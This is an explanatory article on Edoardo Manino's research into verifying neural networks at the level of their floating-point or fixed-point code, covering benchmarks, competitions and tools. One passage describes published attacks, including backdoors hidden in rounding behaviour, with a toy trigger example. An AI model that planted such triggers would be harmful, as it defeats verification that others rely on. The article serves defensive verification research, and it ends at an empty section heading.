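# Edoardo Manino on verifying neural network code and LLM-assisted software verification

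## Who is Edoardo Manino, and what does it mean to verify a neural network?

Edoardo Manino is a computer scientist and Lecturer in AI Security at the University of Manchester who works on the formal verification of neural networks. Formal verification means using a program to prove that a system satisfies a stated property for every allowed input, or to find an input that violates that property. Engineers already use it on hardware and conventional software. Most researchers who apply it to neural networks treat the network as a mathematical function over the real numbers, but the computer that runs it stores each number in limited bits and rounds after each operation. Manino and colleagues argue in much of their work that a proof should cover the network as the computer runs it. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) distinguish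 the ideal function f over the real numbers from f̂, the version a device executes in finite precision, and they want the proof to hold for f̂.

Manino came to the subject from machine learning. The University of Manchester's profile page *Edoardo Manino* lists a 2020 PhD from the University of Southampton in Bayesian machine learning, which represents what a model has learned as probabilities. The page also mentions publications on algorithmic game theory, network science and software testing. At Manchester, Manino belongs to the Systems and Software Security group and works with Lucas Cordeiro, the lead developer of the software verifier ESBMC.

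Cordeiro also led EnnCore ("End-to-End Conceptual Guarding of Neural Architectures"), a project funded by the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council that set the direction of Manino's later work. *EnnCore*, a 2022 paper by Manino, Carvalho and colleagues, describes the project's aims. It cites a survey of the previous ten years of research on cyber-physical systems, which found that most papers checked safety properties only on mathematical representations of networks. The project aimed instead to build a "bit-precise" framework, which reasons about an implementation down to the individual bits. The team combined this with research on explainability, so that a system's users could say what it must never do and have that turned into a formal constraint. The two trial applications were diagnosing cancer from biomarkers and forecasting household electricity use. The project record,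 also titled *EnnCore* and published by the national funding body UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), lists among the results CEG4N, a method for compressing a network while checking that its output stays the same, and NeuroCodeBench, a collection of neural network programs in C for testing software verifiers.

### Networks and properties

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another by passing it through a series of layers. Manino (2026), in *Neural Network Verification for Certified Private Inference*, the slides of a talk given in May, writes the computation as a recurrence. Set x₀ = x, the input, and for each layer i from 1 to L compute

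xᵢ = σ(Wᵢxᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ).

The last vector is the output f(x). Wᵢ is a matrix of weights and bᵢ is a vector of constants. Training fixes both before verification starts. Without the activation function σ, the network could only represent a straight-line relation between input and output. A very common choice is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged.

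A safety property of such a network has the form

x ∈ D_in ⇒ f(x) ∈ D_out.

In words, if the input lies in the set D_in (the precondition), the output lies in the set D_out (the postcondition). A standard test case is ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small networks that advise aircraft on how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network takes five numbers that describe the positions and movements of the aircraft and returns a score for each of five possible advisories. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. A property for ACAS Xu defines a range of encounters and the scores that are not allowed in any of them.

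The best-known safety property is adversarial robustness. Small changes to an image, too slight for a person to notice, can make a classifier change its answer, and an attacker can search for such changes deliberately. A network is robust around an input c, up to a distance ε, if

‖x − c‖ ≤ ε ⇒ arg max f(x) = arg max f(c),

where arg max picks the class with the highest score. Every input within ε of c must get the same label as c. In one benchmark of image classifiers ε is 1/255, so each colour value of each pixel may move by one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The formula compares the network with itself and never with the truth: a network that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit, and does so for every nearby image as well, satisfies it.

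### Why testing is not enough

Testing can fully verify a function of a single 32-bit number, because a computer can try all of the roughly 4.3 billion possible inputs. Manino and colleagues did this for the elementary mathematical functions in their benchmark. Exhaustive testing quickly becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. The five 32-bit inputs of ACAS Xu allow about 10⁴⁸ combinations, and an image classifier may take 150,000 inputs.

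Testers therefore sample, or search in promising directions. A common search, projected gradient descent, changes the input step by step in the direction that pushes the output closest to an error. It finds many faults, but a failed search doesn't prove that there are none. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark whose designers planted counterexamples, inputs that violate the property, where gradient search has trouble finding them, so a tester who relied on that search could pass every one of these unsafe networks.

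A proof covers the whole input set at once, but finding one can take a lot of computation. For the most popular architectures and properties, deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but no known algorithm can always find one, or rule one out, in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network. Much of the difficulty comes from the activation functions. Each ReLU is either off (its input is negative and it returns zero) or on, and for any fixed pattern of on and off, the whole network is a linear function, which is easy to analyse. But the 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network allow up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, so a practical tool must rule out counterexamples in nearly all of them without examining each one.

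### Two families of tools

Neural network verifiers treat the network as a mathematical object and use its layered structure. In his slides, Manino reduces their algorithms to three ingredients: passing sets of values through the layers, encoding the problem for an optimisation solver, and splitting the problem into smaller ones. A toy network shows how bounding and splitting work together. Its input x lies between 0 and 1, its two hidden neurons compute ReLU(2x − 1) and ReLU(1 − 2x), and its output is their sum. The property to prove is that the output never exceeds 1.

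Each hidden neuron, taken alone, can output anything from 0 to 1, so the tool bounds their sum by 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because it doesn't account for the fact that the two neurons are never active together. The tool then splits the input range at ½. When x is below ½, the first neuron is off and the second lies between 0 and 1, so the sum is at most 1. Above ½, the neurons swap roles and the same bound holds, which proves the property for the whole range.

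Tools for real networks use tighter bounds than these intervals. They enclose the bent graph of a ReLU between straight lines, and the method α-CROWN adjusts the slope of the lower line to tighten the final bound as much as it can. The tools also choose carefully where to split, because each split can double the work.

Software verifiers start from program code. They were made for ordinary programs, with loops, memory and finite-precision arithmetic, and they treat a neural network as one more program. ESBMC is the most relevant here because Manino and his four co-authors on the 2025 paper all help develop it. *ESBMC* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026), a survey co-written by the tool's founder, traces it to a 2009 paper on embedded C software from Cordeiro's time as a doctoral researcher at Southampton. The survey counts 43 awards since then at software verification and testing competitions.

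ESBMC is based on bounded model checking. It unrolls a program's loops up to a fixed number of steps, translates every execution up to that bound into one logical formula, adds the condition that the property fails, and passes the result to an SMT solver, which decides whether any values make a formula over numbers, bits or arrays true. If such values exist, they are a counterexample; otherwise, no execution up to the bound violates the property. The bound is a limitation for programs that may run forever, so ESBMC also uses a form of mathematical induction to reason about longer executions. The bound matters less for a network without feedback, because its loops run a number of times known in advance.

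Manino and colleagues illustrate the format with a check that ReLU returns zero for every input that is not positive. With shortened function names, it comes down to this:

```c
float x = any_float();       // x can be any 32-bit value
assume(x <= 0.0f);           // precondition
float y = fmaxf(x, 0.0f);    // ReLU
if (y != 0.0f) error();      // reached only if the property fails
```

The first line gives x no particular value, so the verifier must consider every possible value, including infinities and the special value "not a number". The `assume` line keeps only executions in which x ≤ 0, which also excludes "not a number" because any such comparison with it is false. The solver then checks whether any values of x and y satisfy x ≤ 0, y = max(x, 0) and y ≠ 0. None do, so the program can never reach the error call and the property holds. If the programmer loosened the assumption to x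 ≤ 1, the solver would find a solution, such as x = 1 and y = 1, and the verifier would report it as a counterexample.

The same scheme applies to a full network, but the code between `assume` and the error call grows from one line to thousands of multiplications and additions, each with its own rounding, and the formula grows with it. As a result, software verifiers can only handle much smaller networks than neural network verifiers can.

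Either kind of tool is worth having only if it is sound, meaning that whatever it declares safe is safe.

### VNN-COMP and Manchester's part in it

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared neural network verifiers every year since 2020. Each task, or instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The network comes as a file in ONNX, a common exchange format for trained models, and the property in VNN-LIB, a language based on the one SMT solvers use. The VNN-LIB file states the conditions a counterexample must meet, so a tool proves the property by showing that no input meets them. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, running out of time earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150.

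The competition grew from seven ranked tools in 2025 to thirteen tools in 2026, with 3,618 instances, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track. Vibecheck finished close behind. A team at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

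In his slides, Manino lists 25 benchmarks, with networks ranging from a controller with 275 parameters (the numbers set during training) to the image classifier VGGNet16 with 138 million, and concludes that verification scales to models with more than 100 million parameters. However, the organisers set these networks as tasks, and the list doesn't show how many of the tasks the tools solved. Size is also a poor measure of difficulty. Some of the VGGNet16 properties let only a single pixel vary, while others let all 150,528 input values vary, which makes them much harder to verify. The vision transformers in another benchmark have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters because their designers reduced the number of layers to keep verification feasible.

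Manino has helped organise VNN-COMP. The competition's websites for 2025 and 2026 list Manino and Thomas Flinkow of Maynooth University as benchmark chairs. Manino is also the only co-author from Manchester on both years' reports, and no tool from Manchester appears among the entrants in either year. In January 2026, Manino and seven others organised a half-day session on the competition at AAAI, a large annual AI conference, in Singapore. Manino presented the benchmarks there with Matthew Daggitt and led a demonstration of how to propose a new one.

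The 2025 report credits the benchmark "SAT ReLU" to Manino alone, and the organisers used it again in 2026. In NeuroCodeBench 2.0, 96 C programs follow the same idea. The benchmark is useful because verifiers are software and have bugs. When no tool can find a counterexample, the organisers usually can't tell whether a claimed proof is right. Manino built the SAT ReLU networks so that the correct verdicts were known beforehand, which removes this doubt.

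The construction borrows from the proof that verification is NP-complete. It takes random logical formulas over true-or-false variables, 50 satisfiable and 50 not, and encodes each as a network with one hidden layer. Half of that layer evaluates the formula, using 1 for true and 0 for false. The other half checks that each input is 0 or 1, using the expression x − ReLU(2x − 1), which is zero at 0 and 1 but nowhere in between. A counterexample to the network's safety property then exists exactly when the formula has a solution. While adapting the idea for NeuroCodeBench, Manino and colleagues found that the corresponding condition in an earlier version of the proof holds for every number between 0 and 1 and so excludes nothing, an error their expression corrects.

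The worry about bugs is well founded. In the main track of 2026, Ladner and colleagues recorded incorrect results or missing counterexamples for eight of the thirteen tools. One newcomer had 955 such cases, which its developer attributed to a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. NeuralSAT, in fourth place, had 94, and the winner had one. In 2025 the organisers also found disagreements that were not caused by bugs. Some counterexamples violated the property on one machine but satisfied it on another because the two machines rounded differently.

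## Why verify a network's code instead of its mathematical model?

Most verifiers analyse the ideal function f, but the device runs the rounded version f̂, so rounding can change the verdict. A proof about f applies to f̂ only if someone also shows that the two stay close enough for the property to still hold.

The result of a floating-point calculation depends on the order of the operations as well as the number of bits. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant bits, so it can represent 16,777,216 (2²⁴) but not 16,777,217. If a program computes (16,777,216 + 1) + 1, each 1 is lost to rounding and the result is 16,777,216. If it computes 16,777,216 + (1 + 1), the result is 16,777,218. A neuron may add up hundreds of products, and a compiler or a graphics chip may add them in any order.

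Manino and colleagues illustrate the problem with SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), an activation function used in place of smoother S-shaped curves because it takes less computation. SoftSign never decreases over the real numbers. But in 32-bit arithmetic, the input 15 gives 0.9375, while the slightly larger input 15.00000286 gives a smaller output, 0.93749994.

The error comes from rounding the denominator. Between 8 and 16, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers lie 2⁻²⁰ apart, and the second input is three such steps above 15. Adding 1 carries it past 16, where the spacing doubles. The exact sum, 16.00000286, falls halfway between two representable numbers, and here the tie-breaking rule rounds it up to 16.00000381. The denominator has now grown proportionally more than the numerator, so the quotient drops.

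A drop of 0.00000006 is harmless by itself, but later layers might amplify or absorb it. Finding out which requires analysing the whole implementation.

An attacker can look for cases where such errors matter. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025), which Manino co-wrote, cites two published attacks. Jia and Rinard devised an algorithm that searches for floating-point counterexamples to properties that a verifier has proved over the real numbers. Zombori and co-authors built networks with backdoors that no one can detect without accounting for numerical precision. The sum above suggests how a backdoor can hide. The expression (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ equals 1 over the real numbers but 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, and a malicious designer could attach a hidden trigger to that difference.

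Code can also fail in ways that have no counterpart in f. A loop can read past the end of the array of weights, or an integer can overflow, but f has no arrays or integers of limited size. Manino and colleagues cite two accidents caused by errors in converting between number types in conventional software: the loss of a $370 million rocket and the deaths of military personnel after an air-defence missile malfunctioned. When software verifiers check the network's output, they can also look for such faults in the same program.

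### What a network file leaves open

Cordeiro and colleagues explain that ONNX, the usual file format for networks, doesn't give a verifier a precise description of the rounding. Its documentation describes convolution, the basic operation of image networks, in one sentence, only as taking an input and a filter and computing the output. For details of other operators, it refers readers to libraries such as PyTorch. ONNX also doesn't fix the order of the operations.

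An ONNX file leaves some details of the computation to the software that runs it, and these details vary between programs. For a convolution, the software may use direct loops, matrix multiplication or one of two faster algorithms (Winograd and the fast Fourier transform). These methods give the same result over the real numbers but round differently. The software may also merge neighbouring layers to save time. In softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, it may subtract a constant from every input to prevent overflow, which doesn't change the result in theory. The same ONNX file can therefore run as many slightly different functions f̂.

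Cordeiro and colleagues cite a gap of 2.9% in accuracy when researchers repeated the same training run on different platforms, and 6% for whole image-recognition pipelines. These figures include the effects of training and camera noise, so they are a poor measure of how rounding alone affects a finished network.

According to the paper, either verifying the program itself or proving that guarantees about the model also hold for the program would remedy the problem. Manino and the Manchester group have mostly pursued the first approach.

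### Quantized networks: QNNVerifier

The gap between f and f̂ widens as the number of bits falls, so quantized networks were a natural first application. The group's work on them from 2021 to 2023 still shows what verifying an implementation involves in practice.

Sena, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking*, set out the method, with Manino among the authors. They consider fixed-point arithmetic, in which every number has k bits for the sign and integer part and l bits for the fraction. With l = 6, for instance, the device can only represent multiples of 1/64. Their example is a network with two inputs,

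f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + 4x₂),

whose output must never fall below 2.7. At the input (0.749, 0.498) the exact output is 0.004 + 2.741 = 2.745, which is safe. With six fractional bits the paper reports 2.6867, which is not. A check by hand gives nearly the same number: cutting the inputs down to multiples of 1/64 turns them into 0.734375 and 0.484375, and the output becomes 2.6875. Rounding the inputs to the nearest multiple instead gives 0.75 and 0.5, and an output of 2.75, which is safe again. The verdict depends on the rounding rule as well as on the number of bits.

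*QNNVerifier* (Song, Manino and colleagues, 2021) turned the method into an open-source tool. It converts a trained network into C code, and the user adds the property as `assume` and `assert` statements. The tool then prepares the code for ESBMC in three ways.

It replaces ordinary additions and multiplications with calls to functions that reproduce fixed-point arithmetic for the chosen k and l. ESBMC also translates these functions into the logical formula, so the solver searches over the values the device would compute.

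It also replaces curved activation functions with look-up tables, because solvers handle exponentials badly. If an activation function has slope at most λ on an interval of length L, a table with

N ≥ 1 + Lλ/ε

evenly spaced entries keeps the error below ε. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), has slope at most 0.25. On the interval from −20 to 20 an error of 0.01 therefore requires 1 + 40 × 0.25/0.01 = 1,001 entries.

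Finally, the program analyser Frama-C computes a lower and an upper bound for every intermediate value, and QNNVerifier inserts these bounds as further `assume` statements. In the small network above, if both inputs lie between 0 and 1, then x₁ + 4x₂ lies between 0 and 5, so the ReLU applied to it never switches off and the solver can skip that case. In the experiments, these bounds cut the verification time for some safe properties by up to two orders of magnitude, but did not help when a counterexample existed.

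The look-up tables weaken the claim to verify the real implementation. Unless the device uses the same table, the proof is about an approximation of its code, and Sena and colleagues acknowledge that this can produce wrong verdicts. When they refined the tables from one decimal place to two, one property changed from unsafe to safe. At three decimal places, verification timed out on all 62 properties with known counterexamples, so they settled on two. They also switched off ESBMC's checks on pointers and array bounds, so the experiments tested the argument about arithmetic but not the one about memory.

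The networks were small. One had seven hidden neurons and classified irises by species from four measurements. Another had 14 hidden neurons and recognised vowels in 5 × 5 pixel images. The team checked the first at every bit width from 6 to 32 and the second from 7 to 32. Most runs on small and medium networks finished in minutes, although times spanned six orders of magnitude. Run times increased with bit width only up to about 16 bits.

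The largest test used the 45 ACAS Xu networks with one property, in a 32-bit format that kept only four bits for the fraction. The method proved the property for all 45. Of two verifiers for real-valued networks, Neurify also proved all 45 and Marabou timed out on 13. When restricted to a single thread, Neurify was slower than the method on 24 of the 45. The team chose this property because the other tools timed out on it least often.

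### More bits do not always mean more safety

The iris network produced the most instructive result. Each property requires the network to predict the same species for every input in a box around a typical flower. The 27 properties cover nine box sizes for each of three species. Seventeen were safe at every width. The table shows five of the other ten. S means the verifier declared the property safe, and F means it found a counterexample. The percentage is the size of the box relative to the range of each measurement.

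| Property | 6 bits | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setosa, 40% | S | S | F | S | S | S | S | S | S |
| Setosa, 50% | S | S | F | F | F | F | F | F | S |
| Versicolor, 40% | S | F | S | F | F | F | S | S | S |
| Versicolor, 50% | S | F | F | F | F | F | F | F | F |
| Virginica, 40% | S | F | S | S | F | S | S | S | S |

At 6 bits everything is safe, but probably only because the network can barely distinguish its inputs. It needs all six bits for the sign and integer part, which leaves none for the fraction, and its inputs lie between 0 and 1. Very different flowers therefore become the same input, so the answer has little chance to change.

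The verdicts almost stop changing from 12 bits upwards. Sena and colleagues attribute the changes at narrower widths to the size of the boxes, which are about as large as the network can tolerate, so a small change in arithmetic can flip the verdict. They suggest choosing the narrowest format at which the verdicts become stable. But the 50% box for Setosa is unsafe from 8 to 31 bits and safe at 32, so a verdict that holds over many widths can still change at the next. Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner had already found, in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, that neither robustness nor its absence is monotonic in the number of bits. An engineer therefore has to check the format that the device will use.

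### CEG4N: searching for a smaller network

QNNVerifier can accept or reject a quantized network but can't propose a better one. *CEG4N* (Matos, Bessa and colleagues, 2022), which Manino co-authored, adds a search for better ones. It gives each layer l its own number of bits nₗ and looks for the smallest total that preserves the original network's behaviour. The search alternates between two steps.

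First, a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidates by recombining and mutating them, minimises

n₁ + n₂ + … + n_L

on the condition that the original network f and the quantized network f_q choose the same class for every input in a test set H. At the start, H contains ordinary examples from the data. This step is quick because it only runs the networks. Then ESBMC checks whether the two agree on every input in whole regions around chosen examples. If they do, the search ends. If not, ESBMC returns an input on which they differ, that input joins H, and the genetic algorithm starts again with a stricter test.

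"The same behaviour" can mean two things. Matos Júnior (2025), in *An automated method for neural network quantization refinement*, a doctoral thesis by CEG4N's lead author, covers both. Classification-based equivalence, or Top-1 equivalence, requires the same winning class:

arg max f(x) = arg max f_q(x) for every x in the region.

Norm-based equivalence requires the output values to stay within a tolerance ε:

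‖f(x) − f_q(x)‖ ≤ ε for every x in the region.

Neither definition implies the other. If two scores change from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51, each moves by only 0.02, but the highest-scoring class changes. Conversely, every score can change a lot while the highest-scoring class stays the same. The 2022 paper used only the first definition.

CEG4N found formats of 2 to 4 bits per layer for small classifiers of irises, wheat seeds and handwritten digits, and of 5 to 14 bits for five ACAS Xu networks. For the digits, it succeeded only when at most 10 of the 784 pixels could vary. Both runs in the results table in which all the pixels could vary timed out. Every completed run needed a single iteration, so the first candidate always passed. The experiments therefore show that the method can certify a candidate, but they don't test whether counterexamples can guide the search to a better one.

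The equivalence guarantee also has two limits. CEG4N reduces the precision of the weights, but the C code still computes in 64-bit arithmetic, so the proof doesn't cover a device that also calculates with few bits. The proof also holds only inside the chosen input regions. The iris classifier's accuracy fell from 93.33% to 83.33% after a successful verification, so the two networks must disagree on some inputs.

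Matos and colleagues compared CEG4N's accuracy with that of GPFQ, a quantization method that they adapted for the comparison and that offers no such proof. On the iris data, GPFQ reached only 23.33%, against CEG4N's 83.33%. The claim of "up to 72% better accuracy" appears to come from this case, since the 60-point difference is 72% of CEG4N's score. On the digits, GPFQ was slightly ahead, with 91.29% against 86.7% for one network and 92.59% against 92.57% for the other. The journal version, *Counterexample Guided Neural Network Quantization Refinement* (2023), raises the claim to 163%. The thesis adds a set of colour photographs and a second verifier, NNEquiv, but still reports problems with larger networks.

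### Later verifiers for quantized networks

Other groups soon found a faster route that doesn't go through program code. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *QVIP*, translate a quantized network into integer linear programming, the problem of finding whole numbers that satisfy a set of linear inequalities. Rounding fits this form well. The statement that y is u rounded to the nearest integer becomes

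y − u ≤ ½ and u − y < ½.

QVIP handled networks of 858 to 894 neurons with 4 to 10 bits, and was two orders of magnitude faster than the best earlier verifier for such networks, which used an SMT solver. The QVIP paper also found that robustness can improve greatly with more bits if training takes the quantization into account. The erratic pattern in the iris table may therefore be partly due to quantizing a network only after training it.

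Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, moved closer to deployed systems by modelling the quantization scheme that PyTorch uses, including how it scales numbers and clips them to the available range. Their tool first tries fast interval bounds and a gradient search for counterexamples, and runs the exact solver only if these fail. It verified networks more than twice as large as earlier tools could. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Verification for delta-Equivalence of Neural Network Quantization*, addressed the same question as CEG4N, whether a quantized network stays close to its real-valued original, and split the proof into parts that run in parallel.

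This progress partly weakens the case for verifying code. Integer addition gives the same result in any order if nothing overflows, so a mathematical model of an integer network can include the rounding exactly. Cordeiro and colleagues note the same advantage. Such a model still omits memory errors, and it is accurate only if the device follows the scheme.

### Would a safety margin be enough?

The obvious objection to verifying code is that neural network verifiers can handle far larger networks than software verifiers can. A proof about an idealised network may be worth more than no proof about the real one. The objection is stronger if there is an easy way to extend that proof to the device.

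A safety margin is one such way. Suppose a verifier proves that, for every input in a region, the score of the correct class c exceeds every other score by at least m over the real numbers. Suppose also that rounding changes each score by at most δ. Then for any other class j,

f̂_c(x) − f̂_j(x) ≥ (f_c(x) − δ) − (f_j(x) + δ) ≥ m − 2δ.

If m is greater than 2δ, the device also chooses c, and nobody needs to analyse its code bit by bit.

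The argument now depends on the size of δ. For a sum of n products in 32-bit arithmetic, a standard result bounds the error by about n × 2⁻²⁴ times the sum of the products' absolute values, whatever the order of the additions. For a thousand products, that is about 0.006% of that sum. The bound also reveals the toy backdoor, because it allows an error larger than 1 for an expression that contains 2²⁴. But the weights in later layers can enlarge these errors, and a worst-case bound soon becomes pessimistic. The bound for sums also doesn't automatically apply when the software switches to Winograd or Fourier convolution, which combine the numbers differently.

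With few bits, the margin has to be large. In the network of Sena and colleagues, cutting an input down to a multiple of 1/64 changes it by less than 1/64. The absolute values of the four weights add up to 10, so the output can change by up to 10/64, or about 0.16. To guarantee an output of at least 2.7 on the device, one would have to prove at least 2.86 over the real numbers, and any property that holds by less than this margin would remain unproved.

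A verifier can also account for rounding by widening the bounds at each operation to include the device's largest possible rounding error. Sena and colleagues themselves wrote in 2021 that methods for real numbers can "be easily extended to cover floating-point implementations". The verifier's own rounding is a separate source of error. If the verifier only rounds its lower bounds down and its upper bounds up, its arithmetic can't invalidate the proof, but the proof is still about f. To cover f̂, it must add the device's errors. Checking proofs with exact arithmetic has the same limit. Cordeiro and colleagues describe such a checker for Marabou's proofs. It is slower than a floating-point checker and protects against mistakes in the verifier, but it doesn't address the difference between the model and the program.

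Margins or widened bounds seem more practical for a large floating-point network on a graphics chip, because the low-level code is often unavailable and software verifiers couldn't handle it anyway. The case for verifying code is strongest for a small network on an embedded device, where the number of bits is low, the C program is fixed and available, and a bad array index can do as much damage as a wrong classification.

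## How well do software verifiers handle neural network code, and can language models repair it?

Software verifiers are also most likely to succeed on small embedded programs. The Manchester group built a benchmark of neural network programs with known answers to measure how well verifiers do. *NeuroCodeBench* (Manino, Menezes and colleagues, 2023) presented the first version, with 32 networks and 607 safety properties. The group ran six leading verifiers on it, and all six had a high ratio of incorrect to correct verdicts.

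The six verifiers came from SV-COMP, an annual international competition of software verifiers that began in 2012. Its tasks are tens of thousands of C programs, from small tests to device drivers. In 2023 it had no dedicated set for neural networks or the C maths library. The group therefore wrote NeuroCodeBench in the competition's format, and SV-COMP added it for the 2024 edition.

For version 2.0, Manino and colleagues expanded the benchmark to 912 C programs, 450 of them safe and 462 unsafe, so a tool can't score well by always giving the same answer. The simplest programs call a single maths function such as the exponential. Others contain one activation function or one small layer, and the largest contain whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. Most of the network code comes from onnx2c and keras2c, two existing tools that turn trained networks into plain C for microcontrollers.

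### Where the right answers come from

The team relied on exhaustive testing for 211 programs, which cover the maths functions, the activation functions and a set of networks with a single input. The 58 properties of maths functions include identities such as log(exp(x)) = x, and 16 of the 58 fail in 32-bit arithmetic.

Another 370 programs have answers that follow from how the team built them. Some are Hopfield networks, which correct errors in a pattern of +1s and −1s. These restore a pattern of all +1s. In the first step, each neuron applies an activation function, here SoftSign, to its own input. In each later step, it applies SoftSign to the sum of all the neurons' outputs.

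Suppose there are four neurons. The first input can be anything from −1 to 1, and the other three are 1. Over the real numbers, raising an input never lowers an output, so it is enough to run the two extreme cases:

| Input | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 1, 1, 1) | (−1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2) | 1/2 | 2/3 | 8/11 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1/2 | 2/3 | 8/11 | 32/43 |

A single number means all four neurons have that output. After four steps, every output lies between 8/11 (about 0.727) and 32/43 (about 0.744), so the property "every output is at least 0.7" is safe and "every output is at least 0.73" is unsafe. SoftSign can dip slightly in 32-bit arithmetic, so the argument strictly needs a threshold that leaves a little room for rounding. In version 1.0, one Hopfield program had the wrong label because its output approached 1 without reaching it for every input. The team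 and the SV-COMP community corrected ten programs in all.

The remaining 331 programs come from VNN-COMP 2022. To check the unsafe ones, the team ran the C code on the counterexamples that the competing tools had found. It reproduced a violation for 206 of 208 properties and dropped the other two. There is no comparable check for the 125 safe programs. Their labels depend on proofs about the real-valued network, and the team writes that it has "no option but to trust" them. More than a quarter of the benchmark's "safe" labels therefore depend on the assumption that rounding makes no difference, which verifying code is supposed to remove. These labels did not inflate the error counts in the main experiment, because no tool contradicted them.

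### Eight verifiers, 912 programs

Manino and colleagues tested eight verifiers, using the versions and settings that the verifiers' developers had chosen for SV-COMP 2024. Each verifier had 900 seconds of processor time and 15 GB of memory per program. In a second experiment, the team added source code for the maths functions from MUSL, an open-source C library, to each program. The table counts the verdicts in both experiments. If a verifier gave up on a program or ran out of time or memory, there is no verdict for that program.

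| Verifier | Correct | Incorrect | Correct with MUSL | Incorrect with MUSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 354 | 25 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 147 | 3 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 123 | 5 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 46 | 45 |
| CPAchecker | 37 | 0 | 46 | 17 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without MUSL, the average verifier was right on 11% of the programs, wrong on 3%, and gave no verdict on the rest. CBMC, the bounded model checker from which ESBMC descends, solved the most programs, but a quarter of its verdicts were wrong.

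All the incorrect verdicts from CBMC, Pinaka and UAutomizer were false alarms, which waste an engineer's time but don't let a faulty program through. CBMC also returns the full counterexample, so a user can run the program on the reported input and check whether the property fails. PeSCo's ten errors were worse because it declared unsafe programs safe. All ten were on networks that encode logical formulas.

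The verifiers did much worse on larger programs. On programs with a single layer, the average verifier was right 42% of the time, although these layers had only 2 to 10 inputs. The rate was lower for activation functions (25%) and maths functions (16%), probably because more of those programs call the maths library. For whole networks, the average rate ranged from 9.8% in the easiest category down to zero.

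ESBMC solved 124 of the 201 programs that contain a single function or layer, but only 38 of the 711 that contain a whole network. Among the networks that encode logical formulas, it solved all twelve with five variables, which have at most 322 parameters, but only four of the twelve with eight variables and none of the larger ones. In another category, it proved no network safe beyond the smallest width. The wider networks it solved were all unsafe, and finding one counterexample is easier than ruling out all of them.

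### Supplying the maths library

Many false alarms come from calls to functions such as the exponential or the cosine. If a verifier doesn't have the code of such a function, it has to assume something about the result. CBMC usually allows any number, or any number in a reasonable range, such as −1 to 1 for the cosine. The solver can then pick a value that the real function would never return for that input and report a violation.

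The IEEE 754 standard for floating-point arithmetic doesn't require a language to provide an exponential function, and the 1999 C standard leaves the accuracy of its maths functions to each implementation. The benchmark's labels are based on every function returning the correctly rounded result, so some could be wrong for a device with a less accurate library.

Adding the MUSL code removes the guesswork but gives the solver more code to analyse. Across all eight tools, incorrect verdicts fell from 225 to 95 and correct ones from 793 to 716. The abstract reports "no visible improvements", which understates the result. CBMC's incorrect verdicts fell from 121 to 25 and Pinaka's from 82 to 5, with little change in the number of correct ones. But UAutomizer, 2LS and DIVINE stopped giving verdicts, and CPAchecker and PeSCo made more errors. A second library, CORE-MATH, which aims for correct rounding,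 also reduced the false alarms from CBMC and Pinaka, though by less.

### What the benchmark did for ESBMC

After version 1.0 came out, developers had time to fix their tools before SV-COMP 2024, and several told the group that they had done so in response to the benchmark. The clearest record is ESBMC's own. Manino and colleagues ran nine years of its competition versions on version 2.0:

| Year | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
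|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 110 | 170 | 166 | 211 | 421 | 436 | 162 | 231 | 114 |
| Incorrect | 83 | 123 | 123 | 115 | 315 | 295 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The jump in 2022 came from a bug in k-induction, ESBMC's form of mathematical induction. The method first checks that no violation occurs in the first k steps. It then checks that k steps without a violation can never lead to one at the next step. If both checks succeed, the property always holds. The faulty implementation accepted unsafe programs. In 2023, ESBMC declared 555 programs safe, and 210 of them were not. Nobody noticed the bug until NeuroCodeBench exposed it.

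The repair cut incorrect verdicts from 295 to zero, but correct verdicts also fell, from 436 to 162. Many of the earlier correct verdicts were probably lucky, since a tool that reports most programs as safe will often be right by accident. The 2025 version solved more programs but again made errors, reporting ten unsafe programs as safe. The 2026 version made no errors but solved only 114 programs, fewer than in 2024. The paper describes ESBMC's progress as "non-monotonic but constant improvements". These results show that ESBMC has become clearly more reliable since 2023, but the number of programs it can verify has not risen steadily.

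The co-authors, who all help develop ESBMC, write that they made no changes to it for the study and treated it as an external tool. But ESBMC's developers had already worked on the failures that version 1.0 of the benchmark revealed, and two thirds of the programs in version 2.0 come from version 1.0. The ESBMC team knew these programs best, although they were public and other teams could use them too.

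### Repairing code with a language model

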